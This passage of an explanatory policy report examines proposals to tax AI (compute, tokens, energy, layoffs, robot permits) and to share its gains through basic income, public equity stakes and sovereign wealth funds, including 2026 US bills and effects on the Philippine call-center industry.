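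ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also argues that a compute tax would drive investment abroad. While chips are scarce, though, part of the tax would probably come out of chip makers' profits, because customers are already paying as much as they are willing to. The bigger risk is that lower profits lead to fewer chip factories later.

Better engineering can also reduce the revenue from a tax on computation. Irwin, Wu and Barez, three Oxford researchers whose own proposal comes next, give the example of a model that writes a website. If engineers halve the computation it needs, the tax halves too, although the website is worth as much as before and displaces the same work.

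### Taxing tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would instead tax *tokens*, the small chunks of text, often a few letters or a short word, that language models read and write. AI companies bill many of their customers by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company that sold $1 worth of tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Their tax would apply only to final users and to AI companies above a certain revenue, and governments would collect it where the customer is. A country with no AI companies could therefore tax its citizens' use of foreign AI.

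Irwin and colleagues also think the tax would be easy to enforce, and rate it as highly auditable. They propose that cloud companies, which run the models, check the token counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model based on average use. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model itself. But they admit that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so for now every serious check would require an inspection, the method companies will resist most. A firm could also avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own chips, because there would be no sale to tax. To find such firms, they suggest an international register of advanced chips.

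Much of this machinery may be unnecessary, because a tax charged as a percentage of the price needs an invoice, not a count of tokens. A fixed tax per unit does require counting, and its effects depend heavily on how the unit is defined. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, puts a price on computational processing and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, or about 1,700 words of English text, according to Leahey (2026). A ten-megabyte video clip would contain a thousand such units, so at the same rate per unit it would be taxed far more than a legal contract, even if the contract were worth more. A fixed tax also becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% when the tokens cost $10, and doubles the price when they cost $1.

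The more serious weakness is the exemption for business use. Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a way to stop the tax system favoring machines over workers. But a law firm that replaced ten paralegals with AI would pay no tax on its tokens, while a student with a chatbot subscription would. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to tax consumption without slowing production, and Korinek and Lockwood endorse token taxes on that condition. Taxing business use would do more for the paralegals, who get very little from the exemption, but it would also raise costs for every firm that uses AI to assist its staff.

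### Which taxes last as automation advances?

Growiec and colleagues rank the tax options by how much each would reduce inequality if the government paid the revenue out equally. The table shows their long-run results alongside Korinek and Lockwood's view of when each tax does the least economic damage.

| Tax | When to use it | Long-run effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income, including compute and robots | Supporting role at first, main role once AI systems absorb most output | Lower |
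| Land and energy | Land at any time; energy not ranked | Lower, but less reliably |
| Consumption | Main role while people consume most output | Lower, by less than a capital tax |
| Tokens | Early, on final use only | No change |

Only universal basic capital, which the next section covers, does better than a capital tax, because it spreads ownership as well as income. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to work well at first, perhaps better than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own other capital. But in every scenario they consider, software eventually becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks toward zero, and so does the tax's revenue.

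The ranking compares taxes only by their effect on inequality and leaves out how much each would discourage investment, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern. The ranking and their analysis can therefore both be right, even though capital taxes come near the top of the ranking and have only a minor role early on in the analysis.

The prediction about tokens depends on software growing faster than the hardware it runs on. In the simple version of the model used earlier to illustrate wages, software initially earns 25% of income. If AI grows 100-fold while physical capital stays fixed, software's share falls to 2%. If physical capital also grows 100-fold, software's share rises to almost 50%. Growiec and colleagues also assume that physical capital and the supply of instructions eventually grow at the same rate. By their own formulas, this would keep the shares constant instead of sending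 capital's share to 100%.

They don't test the prediction on data, and current profits are weak evidence either way. Ramzanali's account fits the prediction, because the companies that sell infrastructure and distribute AI make large profits while the specialist model developers lose money. But Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low to grow, so software income could rise before it falls. Competition from free models pushes that income down. If a few suppliers locked in their customers, as Carvalho fears, software income might not fade. Some hardware profit also comes from chip designs, which are ideas that can be copied, much like software.

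The token tax in the model also differs from the one Irwin and colleagues propose. In the model, the tax falls only on income from software, but a real token price also covers chips and electricity. If a company charges $10 for a batch of tokens and spends $8 on hardware and power to produce them, a 10% tax collects $1, and 80 cents of that comes from the hardware and power. A token tax on all uses would therefore keep some of its base even if software became almost free. The exemption for business use probably threatens the tax's revenue more than the shrinking share of software does.

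### Taxing energy and layoffs

An energy tax is simple to collect because data centers already have electricity meters. AI companies would pay it and pass much of it on to customers. It can also make them pay for pollution they cause. They could avoid it by using more efficient chips, which might be a benefit, or by building elsewhere. But it can't replace taxes on wages. The International Energy Agency estimates that American data centers used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024. Raising 1% of GDP from that much electricity would take a tax of about $1.70 per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what households pay for power. Even if data centers now use twice as much, the tax would still be about five times what households pay.

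Taxes on automation charge an employer for replacing people, for example through a fee for each layoff or a surcharge for each displaced worker. They have the best claim to correcting a specific harm, since Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a firm that automates ignores the sales its rivals lose as a result. Korinek and Lockwood also describe work by Korinek and Stiglitz finding that taxing technology that replaces labor can push inventors toward tools that help workers, though this stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

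A layoff tax would miss much of AI's effect on employment. Firms exposed to AI seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff, and a new company that starts with five employees and relies on software has no layoffs to tax. The tax would fall mainly on older firms with large workforces, and might make them slower to hire. Its revenue would also shrink as automation advanced, because a firm would pay only once for each worker it replaced.

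### Selling permits to build chips and robots

A government could also limit the number of chips and robots and sell permits to build them. Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend this in Plan A, part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The main purpose is to slow AI down enough to make it safe, but the permits would also raise money. Participating countries would confine AI-driven industry to closely monitored zones and cap the production of robots and compute at four times the previous year's. Companies would bid for permits and could trade them, and the state would pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend".

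In the plan's scenario for 2032, the United States caps robots at 80 million, each permit costs about $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000. If companies had to buy permits for all 80 million robots that year, robot permits alone would raise $16 trillion, enough to pay the dividend to every American. That revenue equals about half of today's GDP, though output in the scenario grows by more than 80% a year from 2033. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

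Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a capital tax whose revenue goes to everyone, with the advantage that companies pay before they build and so have less to hide afterwards. The permit price also adjusts by itself, whereas legislators would have to keep changing a tax rate as robots became more profitable. The drawback is that the cap deliberately stops companies from building useful machines, since the resulting scarcity makes the permits valuable.

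*Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly sympathetic review, doubts several details. It expects permits to cost more than $200,000 and the cap to slow growth considerably. China and the United States would struggle to agree on caps, because China has more robots and the United States would resist limits based on existing numbers. They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The cap might also come too late, since the reviewer's median forecast for a large shock to jobs is 2031.

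Permits don't depend on that scenario. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market-based permit system to make AI companies use computing power more efficiently. But raising trillions of dollars from permits would require extremely profitable robots and an international agreement to restrict them, neither of which exists yet.

### What had legislators proposed by December 2026?

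American lawmakers put forward at least five such taxes in 2026.

| Sponsor | What it would tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Energy used by data centers | Spreading the gains from the AI boom |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | The stock of the largest AI companies, once, at 50% | A public investment fund |
| Representative Greg Casar | Tokens, especially where AI leads to job cuts | Public jobs |
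| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centers, which would also lose some tax breaks | Affected workers and communities |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Computational processing | An "AI Horizon Fund" for workers |

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes the proposals circulating in June, including Warren's. The Sanders bill would take payment in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). It grew out of a proposal by law professors, who describe it in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. A one-time tax on existing wealth does no damage if investors are sure it will never be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical because investors would have little reason to believe that after the first one.

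Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* covers Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) covers Kelly's bill. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes should achieve. The two bills fit this criticism. Kelly and Casar both want to help workers, but a tax on processing would apply equally to a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a firm that uses it to cut staff.

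Four of the five sponsors are Democrats, and the fifth, Sanders, is an independent who caucuses with them. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress throughout 2026, and none of the proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

No country appears to have enacted a general tax on tokens, compute or robots. South Korea came closest in 2017, when it reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. Newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax. Some existing taxes apply to AI indirectly. Chicago taxes rented computing power, including cloud services, and several European countries tax the revenue of large digital companies. In 2025, Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption on electricity for large data centers and began charging them an annual fee.

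Many other American states still exempt data centers from sales tax or reduce their property tax. Ending those tax breaks would raise much less than a new tax on capital, but states could do it without defining what counts as a robot or measuring AI token use.

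## Should people receive a basic income or own a share of AI companies?

Wage insurance, training and public jobs are designed for an economy in which most people earn a living by working. If that changed, a government could give everyone a share of the economy's output in one of two ways. A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, usually funded by taxes. *Universal basic capital* (UBC) gives everyone a share in productive assets, which pay each person a return. The two may look the same to someone receiving $1,000 a year, but they differ when profits rise or fall, or when politicians want to spend the money on something else.

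### What would a basic income cost?

Dynan and colleagues use the example of a basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Paying that to every American would cost more than $5 trillion a year, or about 16% of GDP. The federal government spends only slightly more than that on everything except defense and interest.

Congress could not sensibly pay for a basic income by abolishing other programs. A retiree with an average Social Security pension would lose Medicare and more than a third of the pension. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found that a basic income would give a much larger share of its money to childless working-age adults without disabilities than existing programs do. To protect current beneficiaries, Congress would have to raise most of the $5 trillion through new taxes.

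The total overstates how much money would change hands, because most people would both receive the payment and pay toward it. Under a flat 16% tax on all of the country's income, someone with an income of $40,000 would pay $6,400 and receive $15,000, a gain of $8,600. Someone with $300,000 would pay $48,000, for a net loss of $33,000. Everyone with an income below about $94,000 would gain. But the tax would come on top of existing taxes, and the rate would have to be higher than 16% because no tax reaches all income.

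Fast growth would make a fixed payment much cheaper relative to the economy. If the economy grew by 10% a year for ten years, a payment of $15,000 a person would fall from 16% of GDP to about 6%, close to the transfer that Tabarrok calculated for the techno-optimist case. But by then the payment would also be much smaller relative to average income.

### Do people stop working?

In the largest American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. They picked the recipients at random from low-income volunteers aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40% to the average recipient's household income. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund the study.

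Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by about as much. The first version of the paper, in 2024, reported that recipients' employment rate was 2 percentage points lower than the control group's and that their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. A later revision raised those gaps to about 4 points and $2,000. Recipients were still far better off financially, since their payments were $11,400 a year larger than the control group's. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't find better jobs, and their stress fell in the first year but the improvement didn't last.

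A German trial of basic income found no drop in work. Bernhard and colleagues (2025) gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with about 1,580 people who didn't get the money. Participants were 21 to 40, lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. The recipients reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction, and saved a large part of the money.

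The two results may be closer than they look. If weekly hours typically vary by about 12 from person to person, the average for the German trial's 122 recipients is accurate only to within about two hours, so the trial could easily have missed a drop as small as the American one. The American trial had eight times as many recipients, so its estimate is more reliable. It implies that people given $1,000 a month work between one and three weeks less a year.

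### What can't a small trial show?

Neither trial tested a basic income as a government would run it. The recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so few would have given up a career for it. The payments were also smaller than $15,000 a year, and nobody's taxes went up to fund them. Daruich and Fernández (2024) used a model that includes the taxes and found that a basic income would reduce saving and education enough to leave later generations worse off. Dynan and colleagues note that other models reach a range of conclusions.

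Trials also can't show what happens when a whole country gets the money at once. Landlords might raise rents, but shops would have more customers and hire more staff. The best evidence comes from Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part time. Unlike the trials, the dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but it is about a tenth of $15,000.

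All of this evidence comes from economies with plenty of jobs, and a drop in work would matter less if AI left too few jobs for everyone who wants one. In the survey described earlier, Americans preferred guaranteed public jobs to a universal cash payment by 39% to 31%, and most of the rest were unsure. Younger people leaned further toward jobs, so support for a basic income may not grow as they replace older voters. Respondents weren't given the option of a share in companies.

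### Why would ownership grow with the economy?

A basic income stays at the level the law sets until legislators raise it. They could tie it to GDP or to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect the people who pay for it to lobby against that. An equal payment also leaves the dollar gap between rich and poor unchanged, so its effect on inequality depends largely on who pays the tax that funds it.

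Income from publicly owned shares would rise as capital income grew, without a vote to increase it. If the public owned 10% of all the capital in a $32 trillion economy, and capital earned 40% of income, the public's part would come to about $3,700 a person. If AI then doubled the economy and raised capital's share of income to 90%, the same 10% would earn about $16,800 a person, while a basic income fixed at $3,700 would not change.

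Public ownership works only if the public's holding keeps up with the economy. In 1980, the most valuable American companies were IBM, AT&T and Exxon, and a fund that bought shares in only those three would have missed most of the growth since. If software's share of income fades as the Growiec model predicts, a public stake in software companies could shrink just when people most needed it. It would be safer for the public to own a small share of every company than a large share of a few.

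Dynan and colleagues see other advantages of public shares over a tax on profits. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling off public shares would be harder. People may also see a dividend as income they have earned and a transfer as charity. Finally, a company that moves its profits to Ireland pays less American tax, but it does so to earn more for its shareholders, who would include the public.

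Alaska gives a reason to doubt the political advantage. According to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the state's fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. Five percent of each resident's share would be $6,000, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000. State politicians set the dividend each year and have used much of the fund's income to pay for government. The fund has survived, as Dynan and colleagues would predict, but the payments have shrunk.

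### Should people be able to sell their share?

Suppose everyone receives shares worth $25,000 that pay $1,000 a year. Someone who is behind on the rent has good reason to sell, usually to someone who already has money. After enough of these sales, ownership would be nearly as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise UBC would stop reducing inequality.

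In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a tradable voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and company managers and a few investors ended up with much of the country's industry. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a way to avoid this. Citizens would buy shares with coupons that nobody could exchange for money, and would return their shares when they died.

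A ban on selling also has a drawback, because people couldn't sell their shares to pay for an operation or a deposit on a house. Borrowing against the shares would have to be illegal too, or lenders would end up with the dividends. Dynan and colleagues describe a compromise in which people could cash in part of their claim with the government after certain life events, so the shares would never reach the market.

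### A state fund or individual accounts?

A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public or the budget. The government would choose the investments, which keeps costs low and protects people who have never managed money. In return, legislators would have to make some difficult choices:

- If the government borrows to buy shares, it is betting that they will earn more than the interest.
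- Much of AI's value may arise before companies sell shares to the public. A fund that wanted some of it would have to invest in start-ups, and some of those would fail publicly.
- Budget forecasters might count the expected returns without allowing for risk, and Congress might then spend money that never arrives.

Individual accounts would give each person an asset in their own name. In one version that Dynan and colleagues describe, everyone gets shares in an index fund of the whole American stock market at adulthood and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling before old age. This version gives people the strongest sense of ownership, but also the most ways to lose what they own. In another version, each person holds a claim on a state fund, can't trade it, and converts it into a pension in old age. That would protect people better, but it would feel much like Social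 Security.

The two also differ in timing. A fund that pays everyone a dividend helps a 50-year-old accountant in its first year, while accounts that open at birth or at 18 do nothing for the workers most likely to lose their jobs in the next decade.

### What have companies and politicians proposed?

In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would start with donated shares and need no taxpayer money, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). By July, the company was discussing giving the government a 5% stake in itself. That stake would be worth more than $40 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the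 US government* that Altman wants other leading AI companies to give 5% as well.

President Trump likes the idea. "It would make 'em rich," he said of the American public, quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026). The table shows how much each person would receive, assuming a population of 342 million and a fund that pays out 4% of its value each year.

| Public stake | Value | Per American, once | Per American, each year |
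|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $43 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $175 | $7 |
| 5% of all the companies Sanders's bill would cover | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| Enough to pay everyone $15,000 a year | $128 trillion | $375,000 | $15,000 |

For a 5% stake to pay each person $1,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $170 trillion, more than five times the country's GDP. A stake the size OpenAI has offered is therefore no substitute for a basic income. At most, it is a small bet that the companies will become enormous.

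Norway's fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, close to the amount in the last row. Norway built it from oil revenue over about three decades, and its governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year on public services instead of sending out checks.

### What is the Trump administration considering?

According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump Accounts are investment accounts that Congress created in 2025 for children, with $1,000 from the government for those born from 2025 to 2028. Most American adults would get nothing directly from Bessent's proposal.

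The law is a further obstacle. Fortune reports that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to route them through a government-affiliated body. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. But Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one.

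The administration has nonetheless taken stakes in other companies, including Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) compares these holdings with the bank rescue of 2008. Congress gave that program its own inspector general and an oversight panel, neither of which the current stakes have. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning what the banks did with the money. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, called the current stakes "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

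Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the July conversations about the OpenAI stake as very preliminary. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory one-time 50% tax, ten times what OpenAI has offered, on any company with $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office estimates that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000.

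The bill requires companies to pay with newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

The annual payout may be the weakest part of the plan. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying out 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund would take $350 billion a year. Because the fund would own only half of each company and other shareholders would get the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. The payments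 would also leave AI companies with less money for data centers.

The tax also applies whenever a company issues new shares, so it is not just a one-time event. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the public, sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. It has to give the government an equal number of new shares. If the data center is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The public owns $55 billion of that, the new investors own $10 billion, and the original private shareholders own $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The original private shareholders would lose money unless the data center was worth at least twice its cost. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but many young AI firms have no profits to reinvest.

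Congress has not passed the bill. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the plan. Other AI executives favor some form of public ownership. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a permanent fall in demand for labor would probably require long-term income support for much of the workforce, and lists basic income and universal capital accounts as options.

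### Shares for every citizen

Mark Garman's proposal would suit a slower build-up. In the version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms in every industry would transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to citizens. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2026 version in which all firms pay a fraction of their capital liabilities. Neither version requires a definition of an AI company. Sanders's bill does, and it uses a sales threshold and a computing threshold that officials would adjust each year.

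Garman would base each firm's contribution on the share of its sales made in the United States, so a firm couldn't reduce it by moving its headquarters abroad. A company worth $1 trillion that made 40% of its sales there would owe a contribution on $400 billion of its value.

The rate would decide how much this achieved. For example, if companies gave the fund new shares equal to 1% of their existing shares every year, the public would own about 18% of them after twenty years. Investors would lose about 1% a year, much as they would under a small wealth tax, but the government wouldn't have to value anything because it would collect shares instead of cash. The main weakness is that the fund would grow slowly, so if most of the displacement came within five years, it would own only about 5% of the companies by then. Garman's plan remains an academic proposal.

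### Who would control the companies?

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and appoint representatives to company boards. American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that these representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals even against a company's financial interests, and that shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Companies might choose suppliers for their connections to the White House. The commission would also have representatives on the boards of rival firms, which could make it easier for those firms to stop competing. American antitrust law normally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

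Sanders says control is the purpose, because he wants the public to be able to block decisions that would eliminate many jobs. But a commission that slows AI down also reduces the profits that fund the dividend. The $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, and investors would pay less for companies that such a commission could overrule. If prices fell by 30%, a 5% payout would drop from about $1,020 to about $720 a person.

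A fund that doesn't control the companies it invests in avoids most of these problems. Norway's fund buys shares only outside Norway and may hold no more than 10% of any company's voting shares, so its managers have little power over Norwegian business. A United States fund couldn't invest only abroad and still own much of the AI industry, because many of the leading companies are American. It could limit its voting shares in the same way, or take shares without votes. People would then get income but no say in how the companies are run. That would satisfy most economists who support universal basic capital, but not those who see ownership as a way for citizens to keep political power.

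DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that companies trained AI on the books, songs and conversations of millions of people, so part of AI's value belongs to the public. That is a reasonable argument for some public claim, but not for setting the share at half or giving it only to Americans when the material came from all over the world.

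### Would a government go easy on companies it owns?

A government that holds shares in AI companies gains when they grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that this gives the government a financial reason to help them, and that an official deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would also be affecting the government's own investment. DeHaven argues more broadly that the state already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can't do all of that neutrally as an owner.

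The government already has a financial stake in profitable companies because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. Owning 5% of a company's shares would give it a claim on about another 4%, which would change its incentives only slightly. A 50% stake would raise the total to about 60% and change them a lot. Favoritism is the more troubling possibility with small stakes, because a government that owns part of OpenAI but none of its rivals has a reason to write rules that help OpenAI.

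A fund that holds only AI companies gives the public a reason to overlook the harm those companies do to others. A fund that held shares in every company would reduce this problem. If an AI model helped criminals break into banks, the public would share the banks' losses and have less reason to go easy on the company that released the model.

Critics also expect the government to rescue the companies it owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have incentives to make sure they never fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but the government could still help a failing company with contracts or tariffs, and voters who counted on their dividend might ask it to.

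### What if AI shares crash?

If the value of AI companies halved, a payout based on it would halve too, perhaps in the middle of a recession. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true of shares that the government got for nothing, but not of shares it borrowed to buy. If the government borrowed $1 trillion to buy shares and they fell by 40%, it would still owe $1 trillion.

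A better argument for owning AI shares is that they are most likely to be worth a lot when people need the money most, which is if AI succeeds and their work loses its value. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but more people keep their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood, whose argument Growiec and colleagues summarize, see universal basic capital (UBC) partly as insurance against this uncertainty.

Shares in AI companies aren't reliable insurance against losing work to AI, though. AI could replace many workers while fierce competition kept AI companies' profits low, and the gains would then go to chip makers, or to customers through lower prices. Share prices could also crash because investors had paid too much, even while AI kept replacing workers. A fund that owned the whole market would cover more of these cases, so it is a better basis for payments that people would live on.

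### Why would companies give shares away?

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making money. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises simpler motives, such as making friends with Trump or winning government contracts.

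OpenAI's owners could give up 5% of the company and still come out ahead if the government's involvement made the whole company worth 5.3% more. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is $45 billion, which a few large contracts or one blocked regulation might plausibly add. The public's stake would be worth $125 a person, but people might lose more than that through higher prices or weaker rules.

A company's shares are worth the same to the public whatever its motives, and Altman was funding research on cash payments long before Trump's second term. But when a president negotiates with one company at a time, each can ask for something in return. A law that took the same share from every large firm, as Garman proposes, would leave them less to bargain over.

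## What can countries without leading AI companies do?

Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so most governments have little power to tax their profits or own a share of them. When an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with software from California, the Philippines loses the wages, the tax on those wages and the spending they supported. The profits from the software, and most of the tax on them, go to the United States.

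### How a country could become poorer and more equal

Growiec and colleagues allow for this with a term ζ (zeta), the fraction of capital or AI that foreigners own. Leaving out taxes and transfers, the income that stays in the country is

(1 − ζK) × capital income + wages + (1 − ζAI) × AI income

If foreigners own all the AI, ζAI is 1 and the last term disappears. Foreign ownership also reduces inequality at home, because residents have less AI income to divide unequally. In the model, the spread of AI income among residents adds to inequality in proportion to (1 − ζAI)². If foreigners own half the AI, its direct contribution to inequality is a quarter of what it would be if residents owned it all, before allowing for the country's lower average income.

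The table applies this to the ten-person economy, where AI raised output by half and each worker's pay fell to $40,000.

| Who gets the new profits | Output | Local owner's income | Income that stays in the country | Owner's income as a multiple of a worker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before AI) | $600,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 | 3 |
| The local owner | $900,000 | $540,000 | $900,000 | 13.5 |
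| A foreign company | $900,000 | $150,000 | $510,000 | 3.75 |
| A foreign company that also takes most of the local owner's customers | $900,000 | $60,000 | $420,000 | 1.5 |

In the last row, people are more equal than they were before AI and 30% poorer. A 20% tax on residents' incomes would raise $84,000, down from $120,000. GDP would not show the loss, because it counts everything a country produces, whoever owns it. Ireland, where many American companies book their profits, publishes a measure that leaves out much of that income. In 2024 that measure was less than 60% of Irish GDP.

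### What is happening to call centers?

Call centers are a good place to look for such losses, because language models can do much of the work and the customers are often in another country. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. According to the firm's *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, employment had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, which had not happened since 2009. The decline began in rich countries, and the latest drop was the steepest.

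Yet Philippine contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, a 2026 Straits Times article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan.

Both figures can be right because they count different things. The Philippine number covers one country in 2025 and includes back-office work as well as calls. The global count runs into 2026 and includes rich countries that are losing jobs. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 (Contact Center Pipeline, 2026), and some of that work may have moved to Manila. AI could have helped it move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. An early AI translation tool on eBay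 raised international exports by 17.5%.

Employment can grow and still be lower than it would have been without AI. The Philippine outsourcing and information technology services industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an unrealistic goal, because the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year. But the industry also expects revenue of up to $50.5 billion by 2028 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). If both best cases came true, revenue would be 26% higher than in 2025 and employment only 13% higher.

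Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes the industry's plan to move from adding staff to selling more specialized services. So far, few workers have moved into more specialized jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call-center workers who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Punongbayan would judge publicly funded training by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more, which seems a sensible test for a country with little money to waste.

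American politics could hurt Philippine workers as much as AI does. A bipartisan bill in Congress would discourage companies from moving call centers abroad, and Punongbayan expects clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect.

### Taxing AI where people use it

A country can raise money from its residents' use of foreign AI through value-added tax, without a token tax. Since 2025 the Philippines has charged its 12% value-added tax on digital services that residents buy from foreign companies. If Filipino households spent $500 million a year on AI subscriptions, the tax would raise $60 million, or about 50 cents a person. Businesses can generally reclaim value-added tax, so their use of AI would add little revenue.

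A tax on AI use would be a poor substitute for what an exporter of office work stands to lose. If AI took a tenth of the Philippine industry's $40 billion in revenue, the country would lose $4 billion a year. Most customers of the software that replaced the workers would be American, so even a perfectly enforced tax would mostly raise money for the US government. The tax suits a large importer of AI, such as Germany, much better.

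Taxing a foreign company's sales can also provoke its home government. Canada planned a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies, most of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

### Capital flight

Growiec and colleagues point out that capital moves between countries much more easily than people do, so a country that taxes it heavily may lose it. Companies can also move their profits on paper without moving anything else. For example, an AI company's Irish subsidiary can own the model and charge the Philippine subsidiary a license fee that uses up nearly all of the local profit. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

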